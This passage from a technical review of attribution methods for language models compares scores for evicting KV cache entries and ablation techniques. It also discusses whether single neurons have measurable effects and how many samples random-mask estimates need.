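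Goel and colleagues combined their output-change score with older methods, including H2O, TOVA and SnapKV. They fed Llama and Qwen models long prompts in blocks of 128 tokens and evicted entries whenever the cache exceeded a limit. With limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the combination raised H2O's average score on the LongBench collection of long-document tasks by more than 30 percent. TOVA and SnapKV improved less. The version for H2O replaces a_j with rescaled accumulated attention, so its score is no longer the exact output change for any particular query.

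A large change in a head's output may still have little effect on the next token. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, therefore estimate how each deletion would change the model's predictions:

1. Run the model once with the full cache, and keep the attention weights for the last four token positions of the prompt.
2. Use the deletion formula to find the change in each head's output, and add these changes up over the heads of a layer.
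3. Add the result directly to the final residual stream, then use the derivative of the last normalisation and the output matrix to turn it into changes in the logits.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the original and the estimated next-token distributions, over the 128 most likely tokens.
5. Collect twice as many low-scoring candidates as the budget requires. Delete them in batches of up to 512, and recalculate the cost of the remaining candidates after each batch.

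The method deletes a token from all heads of a layer together, so each deletion removes eight cache entries in Llama-3.1-8B. The third step measures only the direct effect and ignores how later layers respond. Unlike most neurons, cache entries usually have a nonzero direct effect, because attention at the last position uses entries from any position directly.

### Tests against real evictions

Hwang and colleagues checked four scores against ablations on Llama-3.1-8B. They drew many sets of entries, ran the model with each set masked, and measured the KL divergence from its normal prediction. The rank correlation with this divergence was 0.45 for SnapKV's attention score and 0.53 for the change in attention output. Converting the change to logits raised the correlation to 0.67 when they added up single-entry scores, and to 0.77 when they evaluated each set as a whole. The last increase shows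 that interactions between entries matter. These correlations are for large sets, so they do not measure how reliably the score would order two individual entries.

The table compares the methods on tasks, with 75 or 90 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's cache deleted. RULER is a set of artificial tests in which the model has to retrieve or combine facts from a long text, here 16,000 tokens.

| Score | LongBench, 75% | LongBench, 90% | RULER, 75% | RULER, 90% |
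|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent attention (SnapKV) | 38.2 | 29.5 | 45.8 | 28.8 |
| Help in reconstructing the text (KVzip) | 40.9 | 35.4 | 50.4 | 33.8 |
| Expected future attention | 43.1 | 36.9 | 51.0 | 36.2 |
| Change in attention output (CAOTE) | 43.4 | 37.8 | 56.1 | 40.6 |
| Estimated change in predictions (Hwang and colleagues) | 44.8 | 41.8 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| Full cache | 47.3 | 47.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

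With 10 percent of the cache deleted, all the methods performed within a point of one another, so the choice of score matters mainly when more of the cache is deleted. The order in the table follows how much of the computation each score takes into account, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because each method kept its own rules for which entries to protect and how to divide the budget among layers.

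Most of the advantage over CAOTE seems to come from converting the changes to logits. On RULER with 8,000 tokens and 75 percent of entries deleted, CAOTE scored 63.1, and the logit method scored 71.9 without recalculation. Recalculating among the preselected candidates raised this to 73.8. Recalculating for every entry raised it to 74.1 but took 6.1 seconds per prompt instead of 1.7. SnapKV took 0.24 seconds. Even with the added 1.7 seconds, the model finished sooner than with the full cache, in 8.1 seconds instead of 8.9.

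The advantage is smaller when a model deletes its own earlier reasoning as it writes. R-KV, which was designed for this case, combines an entry's importance with a penalty for redundancy. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model generated up to 8,192 tokens and kept a twelfth of the generated entries. It answered 80.4 percent of MATH500 questions correctly with the logit score, 79.2 percent with R-KV and 58.8 percent with SnapKV. On a set of competition problems, R-KV was slightly ahead of the logit score, by 21.1 to 20.0 percent.

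Task accuracy is an imperfect test of attribution, because deleting entries can also improve the answers. When Kim and Park used Expected Attention to delete 25 percent of the cache in Llama-3.1-8B, the LongBench average rose from 45.4 to 47.6. An entry whose removal raises accuracy does affect the output, but a method scores higher on accuracy by deleting it. The ranking of methods also depends on the model. TOVA, which uses only the latest token's attention, was the best of the seven methods Kim and Park compared when they deleted 90 percent of the cache in Gemma-3-12B.

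### Gradients through a saturated softmax

Attribution patching can also score cache entries, and it takes later layers into account. With the attention weights fixed, a head's output is linear in the value half of an entry, so any error in the value's score comes from later layers, as it does for a neuron. A key affects the output only through the softmax, where the gradient-based estimate can be badly wrong.

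When only one key changes, its attention weight is σ(s), where σ is the logistic function and s is the key's score relative to the combined score of all other entries. Suppose s is 6 on the original prompt and −1 with the key from the reference prompt. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.73. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 7 × 0.0025, or 0.02. A key that receives nearly all of a head's attention therefore looks irrelevant. When s instead goes from −1 to 6, the gradient predicts a rise of 1.38, although an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

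Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax with the replaced key and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. The score of a key is

Σ over queries Σ_k (new a_k − old a_k) · ∂T/∂a_k,

where the first sum covers every query that can attend to the key. For a query vector, they combine the reference query with the original keys, recompute that query's attention weights and apply the second sum alone.

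Carried out naively, the correction for keys would recompute every attention weight of every query for each of the T keys, so the work would grow with T³. But changing one key multiplies all the other weights of a query by the same factor, so it is enough to find the key's own new weight. If that weight goes from a to a′, the head's output changes by

Δo = (a′ − a)(v − o) / (1 − a).

The computation then grows only with T², and correcting for all keys and queries together takes less than two forward passes. Setting a′ to 0 gives the deletion formula again. Multiplying the change in each head's output by the gradient of the target with respect to that output would therefore score the deletion of every cache entry after a single backward pass. Unlike the direct effect, this score would include an estimate of how later layers respond. None of the eviction methods above uses this score, probably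 because a backward pass through a long prompt takes too much time and memory.

In Pythia-12B, on the prompt about Barcelona, the plain gradient ranked many important keys and queries far too low, and the correction, which recomputes the softmax, moved most of them up. Many of the underrated ones had caused large changes in attention when replaced, which supports saturation as the explanation for their low rankings. The correction still replaces one key at a time, so it would give low scores to both copies of a repeated fact.

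### Hiding, zeroing and rebuilding

Researchers can check a score by ablating the entry in several ways, which measure different things. One way is to hide the entry by setting its attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero and rescales the other weights. For all later queries, this is the same as deleting the entry.

An entry whose key is set to zero still takes a share of the attention, because a zero key has a dot product of 0 with every query and e⁰ = 1. The size of that share depends on the other scores. The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the earlier example could come from scores of −0.5, −1.2 and −2.3, in which case zeroing C's key would raise its weight from 0.1 to 0.53. Because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, the same weights could also come from scores of 4.5, 3.8 and 2.7, and zeroing C's key would then lower its weight to 0.007. If the value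 is also set to zero, the entry contributes nothing to the output but still takes attention away from the others.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, compared these edits on short histories in which a later record either confirmed or replaced an earlier value. They measured how far each edit to the earlier record shifted the log-probability margin towards the right answer, then subtracted the shift caused by the same edit to an unrelated passage. The table shows how much larger this adjusted shift was when the record was out of date than when it was still valid, in natural-log units.

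| Model | Hide the record | Zero keys | Zero values | Zero both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.29 | 2.60 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.98 | 1.89 | 2.86 | 1.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.40 | 0.91 | 2.74 | 2.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.47 | 1.34 | 2.69 | 3.18 |

Zeroing both keys and values had an effect fairly close to that of hiding the entries in three of the four models. In the Llama models, zeroing only the keys had about half the effect or less and did much more damage to accuracy on unrelated questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence interval for that accuracy extended to a loss of 60 percentage points with only the keys zeroed, 7 points with only the values zeroed, and no loss with both zeroed. Zeroing a key but not its value would cause this kind of damage because every query then attends to the old value to some extent, whatever the query is about. The Qwen models lost at most 6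 points, so their other attention scores may be high enough to leave a zero key with little weight.

Timing matters even more, because the model computes the entries of later tokens while the earlier ones are still visible, so part of an entry's content may already be stored elsewhere before it is hidden. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 600 histories of facts and updates. In one, the creator of the character Abe Sapien is Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics. An update then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. They removed the old record by hiding its entries, by compacting (deleting the hidden entries and moving the later ones up to close the gap), or by rebuilding (recomputing all later entries with the old record hidden). They then asked who employed the original creator, which the model can work out only from the removed record. The table gives the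 percentage of correct answers to such questions about the past.

| Model | Nothing removed | Hidden | Compacted | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 44.8 |

Hiding the record caused only about a quarter of the loss that rebuilding did, because later entries held the rest of the information. Rebuilding also helped with questions about the present, where the old record interferes. Qwen3-32B answered 95.7 percent of these questions correctly after rebuilding and 84.2 percent after hiding.

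The right ablation depends on the question. Hiding measures the effect of eviction, because eviction happens after the model has processed the prompt. Rebuilding is needed to find which part of the text an answer depends on, because hiding would score the old record too low. PRKV's multi-step score mixes the two. It counts a token's influence on later entries, but evicting the token after the prompt does not undo that influence.

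Later text can also state the old content outright. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, a later update made a record obsolete, and a note repeated a conclusion drawn from that record. Llama-3.1-70B answered 18 of 50 questions correctly with everything visible, 46 with the old record hidden, and all 50 with the note hidden too.

The choice of target can conceal damage from hiding an entry. In a third test, one record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changed it to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. Hiding the whole first record strengthened the preference for the new value over the old one in all eight models. Yet six models gave fewer complete answers, some because they left out the unit and others because they did not stop writing. The log probability of the correct answer fell in seven models, but that of the old answer fell further, so the difference between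 the two increased. When Zhou and colleagues hid only the number 12, every model answered all 60 questions completely.

### Random masks over the context

Sampling random masks would capture interactions between cache entries, but the closest existing work masks pieces of text instead. *ContextCite* (2024) scores the sources in a prompt, such as sentences, by how much they contribute to a response. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), each ablation removes a random subset of the sources and runs the model once on the shortened prompt to measure how the probability of the original response changes. *ContextCite* then fits a linear model to the results, as COAR does, but uses Lasso regression, which sets most scores to zero, so it needs few ablations if only a few sources matter.

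Every new response requires a new set of ablations. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this by learning from ablations on a training set how far to trust each attention head. Their method, AT2, scores a source as

Σ over heads θ_h · (attention from the response to the source in head h),

and chooses the coefficients θ so that the scores predict the effects of random ablations. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients, which the researcher fits once. Scoring a new response then takes no further ablations, since the model has already computed the attention weights. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for each response. It did so even for models in which the plain average over heads was a poor guide, so attention weights contain useful information once the relevant heads are known. *Real-Time Visual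 Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same kind of features to predict what would happen if a model could not attend to a region of an image.

Each term in AT2's sum corresponds to a group of cache entries, those of one source in one head, but the experiments do not support using a single term as a score for its group. They test only the sum, and they remove the source from the text, which affects all heads and every later entry. Removing text is closer to rebuilding the cache than to hiding part of it, so the scores may not match the effects of evicting entries.

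*CoKV* (2025) estimates a variant of the Shapley value for each attention head from random orders of the heads. It then gives more cache space to heads with high values, but it does not score the entries within a head. Hwang and colleagues drew random sets of entries only to test scores they had calculated another way. No published method seems to estimate scores for individual cache entries from random masks.

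One likely reason is the number of forward passes. COAR used about three ablations per component on GPT-2. At that rate, scoring the 262,144 cache entries of a 1,024-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 800,000 passes, three times as many as ablating each entry alone. Masking each token position in all layers and heads together would leave 1,024 components and take about 3,200 passes. That is practical for a single prompt, but the scores would not show which layers or heads use each token.

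## Whether a single neuron's effect can be measured

Scoring every neuron is useful only if single neurons have effects large enough to measure, and researchers disagree about whether they do. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) finds that single neurons in a small reasoning model do not have measurable effects, and recommends scoring groups of at least a hundred neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different paper from the one on Matryoshka Attribution) ranks neurons individually and finds that the top one or two hundred can control a grammatical choice.

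### Effects below the measurement floor

Mishra wanted to know which parts of a reasoning model to protect when pruning it (deleting parts to make it smaller). A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Mishra used two DeepSeek models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model and two ordinary Qwen models. Each pair had one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The neuron experiments cover only one model family. The neuron counts are for the smaller DeepSeek model, which has 28 layers of 8,960 neurons, or 250,880 in total.

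The target was the average log probability of the tokens in the model's working on grade-school maths problems. Ablating one neuron changed it by a median of 0.000024. Mishra also disturbed the model by about as much as rounding does, which changed the target by 0.0001. Any effect below this measurement floor could be rounding error, and the median neuron's effect is about a quarter of the floor.

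Mishra then checked whether the rankings repeat by splitting the data into two halves, ranking the components separately on each half and computing the correlation between the two rankings, called the split-half correlation. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance. The correlation was 0.06 for single neurons, −0.37 for groups of three ablated together, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. The negative value is probably due to chance, because both halves of the data cover the same groups, and it suggests that these correlations are quite uncertain.

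The last test took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of ablating each group together with the sum of its neurons' single effects. Ablating the whole group made the model worse in 45 cases, but the single effects summed to a negative number in all 50, which would mean that removing the neurons helped. The signs therefore disagreed in 90 percent of groups, and the group's effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

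### Rounding, averaging and the typical neuron

The rise in agreement from 0.06 to 0.78 does not have to mean that importance belongs to groups. Suppose every measurement contains a rounding error of the same size, however many neurons it ablates, and neurons have independent effects that add up. The variance of the true effects then grows with the group size G, while the variance of the error stays the same, and the expected correlation is

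r(G) = G·s² / (G·s² + e²),

where s² is the variance of single effects and e² that of the error. If r is 0.78 for groups of 100, the formula gives 0.52 for groups of 30 and 0.03 for single neurons. Mishra found 0.37 and 0.06, which is reasonably close given how uncertain the figures are. Real but tiny single effects, measured with a fixed error, could produce much the same pattern.

The floor depends on the number format. Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, which keeps between two and three significant digits, whereas float32 keeps about seven. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found bfloat16 too coarse for measuring single-neuron effects in a small Qwen model and repeated the experiment in float32. Higher precision might lower the floor enough to measure these effects, so Mishra's claim that single-neuron attribution is ill-posed under any method is too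 strong.

Mishra's explanation, cancellation between neurons, does not account for the disagreement in sign. If effects add up, a group's effect equals the sum of its members' effects, including any that cancel. The signs can disagree only if the neurons interact or the measurements are wrong. If the errors were independent, the sum would be negative in about half the groups. It was negative in all 50, which would have a chance of about one in 10¹⁵, so the single effects must have something in common.

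One possible explanation is an error shared by all the measurements. If every effect is measured against the same run of the intact model, and rounding makes that run look worse by 0.00001, each single-neuron effect comes out 0.00001 too low. The sum over 100 neurons is then 0.001 too low, while the group's effect is off by only 0.00001. An error a tenth the size of the floor could therefore reverse the sign of the sum. The other possibility is that the neurons compensate for each other's loss, so removing all of them does more harm than the single-neuron effects predict. Repeating the test in float32 would show which explanation is right.

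Averaging over all of the working also makes single effects small. A neuron that changes the log probability of one token in a thousand by 0.1 changes the average by 0.0001, which is right at the measurement floor. A neuron that helps on some tokens and hurts on others may have an even smaller average effect, though its effect on a particular token could still be easy to measure.

Researchers also usually look for the top neurons rather than typical ones, and some of Mishra's own results suggest that the top neurons have larger effects. Ablating the 1 percent of neurons with the highest gradient scores lowered the average log probability by 0.70, while ablating random groups lowered it by at most 0.085. One percent is about 2,500 neurons, so the average drop is about 0.0003 per neuron, three times the floor. Interactions between neurons could account for part of this, so the average doesn't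 measure any single neuron's effect. Across neurons of different ranks, gradient scores also had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects of ablating single neurons. Mishra counted this as a failed validation and so reported neuron results only for groups. But no score could have predicted those measurements that well if they had contained only rounding error.

Mishra also tried to find neurons that matter specifically for reasoning, by subtracting each neuron's importance on comparable text without reasoning. Ablating the top 1 percent of neurons ranked this way lowered the log probability by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the ranking without the subtraction, so the subtraction made the ranking worse at finding the neurons that reasoning depends on.

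### The cost of scoring the answer

Mishra scored the working because the more obvious target, the final answer, is almost useless in these models. The working usually ends by stating the answer, so the model only has to copy it. The negative log probability of the answer tokens was between 0.0001 and 0.004 with the working in view, and 1.2 to 1.7 higher without it. With the working in view, the prediction is so certain that ablating most components can hardly change it. With the answer as the target, one attention head accounted for at least 96 percent of the total importance in the two DeepSeek models, and the order of the remaining heads was nearly arbitrary.

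Whether heads are scored on the working or on the answer matters for pruning. Mishra removed the number of heads that halved each model's accuracy when the scores came from the working. Removing the same number using scores from the answer lowered accuracy by a further 27.6 percentage points in the smaller DeepSeek model and 32.2 in the smaller Qwen model. The gap was positive in all five repetitions for both models. The 7-billion-parameter models had only three repetitions each. Their gaps were −1.1 and 20.5 points, and both intervals included zero.

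Mishra leaves open whether the gap comes from one head dominating the scores. Mishra predicted that the models with the most concentrated scores would lose the most accuracy. Results from the four models did not fit this prediction, but two of them gave very noisy results, and the comparison could not separate the effect of concentration from that of model size. Average log probability was a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. In the larger Qwen model, the heads chosen from the answer scores gave the better log probability but the lower accuracy.

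### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues measured a much narrower behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher logit than "has", and the target is the difference between the two logits. The reference prompt has a singular subject. They used four sentence types, each with 300 pairs of prompts for computing the scores and 40 for testing them.

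One question is whether neurons are a worse unit of analysis than the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. If neurons are worse, a behaviour should depend on many more neurons than features.

For each kind of unit, they kept the k highest-scoring units and replaced the others with their averages over the dataset. They calculated faithfulness with the same formula as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, so 1 means the kept units reproduce the full model's logit difference. Completeness is the same quantity when they ablate the k units and keep the rest, so lower is better. The baselines were MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and published autoencoder features for each of these three.

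Using neurons took about a hundredth as many units as using the coordinates of the MLP output, which earlier comparisons had treated as "neurons". A neuron's activation is a natural unit because each neuron has its own activation function, whereas an output coordinate is only a mix of contributions from thousands of neurons.

With integrated gradients, matching the autoencoder features still took a somewhat larger set of neurons. RelP, a relevance method that takes one backward pass, removed this difference. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness (the abstract gives the order of magnitude, about 100). The count treats a neuron at each token position as a separate unit, and a five-word prompt has more than two million units. In two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons had the same large advantage over MLP outputs and came close to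 the autoencoder features.

This is good evidence that a ranking of single neurons can be informative, but it does not show that each of the 200 neurons has a measurable effect, because every test keeps or ablates the whole set. A neuron might be in the set only because it backs up another neuron, and ablating it alone might change nothing.

Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron in the chat version of the model. They used 50 prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas, and multiplied the activation of a high-scoring neuron in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2. In most of the examples, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas. At least some single neurons therefore have effects far above any rounding error when the target is a specific answer.

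### Later layers that compensate

Even a precise measurement of a single ablation can understate what a component does, because later layers may make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The first known case was the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole layer at a time, replacing its values with those from other prompts, and recorded how much each later layer added directly to the predicted token's logit before and after the ablation.

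In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more. For ablations at middle layers, the changes in later layers together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which some researchers had suggested as the cause of backup heads.

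Part of the compensation came from reduced suppression rather than backup. Several late MLP layers lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, and they lowered it less once the ablated layer no longer promoted it. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the earlier component also stops the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Ablating both still lowers it by 0.3, because no other component has taken over. If the later component were a true backup, ablating both would lower the logit by more than the single ablations suggest, so a joint ablation can distinguish the two cases.

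In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers across several model families, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token.

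Part of the compensation for a removed head came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. If the correct token has a logit of 10, an amplification of 2 percent adds 0.2, which offsets much of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide. For the head they examined most closely, setting its output to zero amplified the stream on every token they tested, while replacing its output with values from other text did so on 91 percent of them.

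They also identified individual neurons that contribute to the repair. When they ablated a late head in Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, and no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16 percent of tokens.

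A newer study, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), questions whether "repair" is the right description. It finds that some components already act as counterweights to others in the intact model. On the task with John and Mary, seven heads responded to the size of the ablation as the paper predicted, and all seven were counterweights. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) gives a clearer example of backup, in ten transformers trained on a sorting task. Ablating components of one class one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating them together lowered it by 43.8.

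None of these experiments ablated single neurons of a language model. If neurons compensated as strongly as Chinchilla's middle layers do, the median effect in Mishra's experiment would be 0.00008 without the compensation instead of 0.000024. That is still below the floor, so compensation of this size could not by itself explain why the effects of single neurons were unmeasurable.

### Measuring every combination

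For a small group of neurons, a researcher can measure every subset instead of guessing about interactions. Shilov and colleagues did this for the six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 100 prompts, they turned off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and tested all 64 subsets. The KL divergence from the normal prediction was 0.06 with all six neurons on and 4.56 with all six off.

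Removing any one of the six neurons left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. With all six removed, the divergence was 4.56, and keeping only the strongest, in layer 14, reduced it to 0.68. This neuron's effect was therefore at most 0.01 with the other five present and 3.88 with them removed. Removing it and a neuron in layer 5 gave a divergence of 0.65, and also removing one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20. Not every group is this redundant. In a group that copies names from the context, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

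Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the right capital from two options. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons reduced the margin between the two answers by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted the effect of each subset almost perfectly, and the same neuron had the largest effect for all ten questions.

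But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so they supplied something the model always needs rather than information specific to Paris or Stockholm. The effects of single neurons were measurable and repeatable under zero ablation, but close to zero when their activations were replaced with those from a similar prompt.

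The other experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question whose answer is Simba, and checked whether the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". The table shows the number of questions for which the model's preference changed in this way.

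| Model | Questions tested | Changed by all 12 neurons | Changed by one neuron | Changed by two subsets with no neuron in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

A single neuron was enough to change the answer in eight of the 28 questions where it changed, while 12 random neurons were never enough. The number depends partly on how strongly the model preferred the right answer at the start, since a small change can reverse a narrow preference. Here too the effects were close to additive, but subsets had, on average, about a fifth less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects. If the neurons backed each other up, the combined effect would be larger than the sum. However, Yavuz chose the neurons largely for their effects when changed alone, so the subsets probably left out most neurons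 that back each other up.

### Whether the results conflict

Mishra found that a typical neuron has no measurable effect on the average log probability of a long piece of working. Arora and colleagues found that a small set of high-scoring neurons controls the choice between two verbs. Both results could hold for the same model, because a set of 200 neurons can determine the choice even if nearly all the others have effects too small to measure.

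The replacement values also make the grammatical task easier. Arora and colleagues average over sentences of the same form, so ablated neurons still carry whatever those sentences share, and the 200 neurons only have to supply whether the subject is singular or plural. Mishra replaced attention heads with averages over many different maths solutions. Ablating neurons that way would preserve far less of the context.

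The practical advice does conflict. Mishra recommends against scoring single neurons at all, and most of the methods described so far do exactly that. An experiment that could settle the matter would use one model, such as Mishra's smaller DeepSeek model, with the 1,000 neurons that have the highest gradient scores and 1,000 random ones. The researcher would ablate each neuron alone on two halves of the data, compute the split-half correlation for both sets, and then change one condition at a time:

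1. **Precision:** repeat the runs in float32. If the correlation rises sharply, rounding caused the low agreement.
2. **Target:** at each point where the model writes the result of a calculation, compare the logit of the correct digit with that of a wrong one. If this gives a repeatable ranking and the average over the working does not, averaging hid the effects.
3. **Replacement value:** use each neuron's value from the same problem with different numbers. Neurons that matter under mean ablation but not here supply something general, like those in the capital questions.
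4. **Background:** ablate each neuron again with a random tenth of the others in its layer already off. If its effect grows well beyond what the same test shows for random neurons, it probably has backups.

With 128 solutions, each condition takes 256,000 forward passes, about as many as ablating every neuron of the model once on a single solution. If the top 1,000 neurons still gave a correlation near zero under all four conditions, Mishra's advice would hold even for the neurons that researchers most want to find. If the correlation were high for the top neurons and low for the random ones, single scores would be usable near the top of a ranking but meaningless further down.

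## How many samples a stable estimate needs

Repeating an attribution calculation rarely gives exactly the same ranking of neurons. The ranking's reliability depends on the number of random draws, prompts and integration steps. Sampling methods draw random masks or noise, and more draws reduce the random error. The prompts are a sample of the behaviour under study, so using more of them brings the average score closer to its value for the behaviour as a whole. Integrated gradients measures the slope at points along a path, called integration steps, and using too few produces the same error on every run. A large number of one does not make up for a small number of another, so ten thousand masks on one prompt give a precise score only for that prompt.

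### Random masks

Take the difference of means for neuron i, with additive effects and a masking rate of p. The other neurons act as noise in this score. Neuron j adds its effect e_j with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)e_j² to each mask. Of m masks, about pm ablate neuron i and (1 − p)m keep it. The difference between the two averages therefore has variance

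p(1 − p) · Σ e_j² · [1/(pm) + 1/((1 − p)m)] = Σ e_j² / m,

where the sums cover all neurons except i. The factors of p cancel, and the standard error is

SE ≈ √(Σ e_j² / m).

Suppose that ten of 10,000 neurons each have an effect of 0.1 and the rest each have an effect of 0.001. The squared effects of the ten large neurons add up to 0.1, and those of the other 9,990 add up to about 0.01. For a large neuron, the sum over the others is about 0.1, so its effect reaches three standard errors when m = 9 × 0.1 / 0.1², or about 90 passes. If one of the remaining neurons had an effect of 0.01, it would need 9 × 0.11 / 0.01², or about 9,900 passes. Ablating each neuron separately takes 10,000 passes and gives all the effects exactly if they are additive.

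The same arithmetic shows that, in general, random masks need fewer passes than single ablations to find a neuron only if its effect is more than about three times the root-mean-square effect of all the neurons, which is 0.0033 here. Random masks are therefore good for finding a few neurons with unusually large effects but poor for ranking the rest.

Ninety passes is also too few, for two reasons. First, at p = 0.01, a given neuron is off in fewer than one of 90 masks on average, so the estimate needs a p near one half or many more passes. Turning each neuron off ten times on average at p = 0.01 takes 1,000 passes. Second, the researcher tests 10,000 neurons at once. By chance alone, the estimates for about 27 of them (0.27 percent) will be more than three standard errors from zero. A neuron whose true effect is exactly three standard errors clears that threshold only half the time. After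 90 passes, the neurons that clear it would include about five of the ten neurons with large effects and 27 ordinary ones.

A threshold of 4.6 standard errors keeps the chance of even one false positive near 5 percent. All ten large neurons reliably clear it after about 540 passes. The neuron with an effect of 0.01 needs about 42,000 passes, four times as many as the exhaustive measurement.

Mishra's figures for the smaller DeepSeek model allow a rough estimate of how many passes real neurons need. If the top 1 percent of its 250,880 neurons each have an effect of 0.0003 and the rest have the median effect of 0.000024, the estimated effect of a top neuron reaches three standard errors after about 37,000 passes. That is about a seventh of the passes needed to ablate every neuron separately. The calculation depends on the neurons' effects being additive, which Mishra's tests of neuron groups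 give reason to doubt.

Using more masks does not remove the part of a score that comes from interactions. For example, a backup neuron that scores 0.03 after a thousand masks still scores about 0.03 after a million.

### What regression and sparsity save

With regression, the other neurons no longer add noise to each estimate once there are enough passes to separate their effects. For 10,000 neurons and a constant, that takes 10,001 passes, the same number as single ablations. If effects were additive and measurements perfect, regression would then recover every effect exactly.

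Its advantage comes when each measurement has an error of its own, such as rounding. If that error has standard deviation τ, the standard error of a regression score on n neurons is roughly

SE ≈ τ / √(p(1 − p)(m − n)).

At the settings Shah and colleagues used for GPT-2, a study of 10,000 neurons would use about 31,000 masks with p = 0.025, and the standard error would be 0.044τ. Using about as many runs to ablate each neuron alone three times would give a standard error of 0.58τ, even if the three rounding errors were independent. Repeating the same ablation on the same prompt usually repeats the rounding error. Joint masks could therefore measure effects smaller than the rounding error of a single ablation.

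In practice, interactions act as a second source of error. Shah and colleagues' scores left about 28 percent of the variation between GPT-2 masks unexplained. If interactions caused all of that, the standard error in the 10,000-neuron example would be about 0.0014, which is larger than the effect of the 9,990 ordinary neurons.

Sparse recovery needs far fewer passes than there are neurons. If only s of the n neurons have an effect, methods such as Lasso can identify them from a number of masks proportional to s log n. For ten neurons among 10,000, s log n is 92, so a few hundred passes should be enough, depending on the constant of proportionality. If 200 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons controlled a behaviour, s log n would be about 2,600.

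Sparse recovery treats the small effects of the ordinary neurons in the example as noise. It still helps, because fitting the ten neurons with large effects removes most of the variance. The remaining sum of squares is 0.01 instead of 0.11, so the estimate for the neuron with an effect of 0.01 reaches three standard errors after about 900 passes instead of 9,900. Sparse recovery doesn't help if a behaviour depends weakly on tens of thousands of neurons, because s log n then exceeds the number of passes needed to ablate neurons one at a time.

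### Random orders

For Shapley values, Hoeffding's inequality gives a budget that holds whatever the distribution of the contributions. If a neuron's marginal contributions all lie in a range of length 1, the average over r random orders misses the true value by ε or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2rε²). To make this hold for all n neurons at once with 95 percent confidence, the researcher needs

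r ≥ ln(2n/0.05) / (2ε²).

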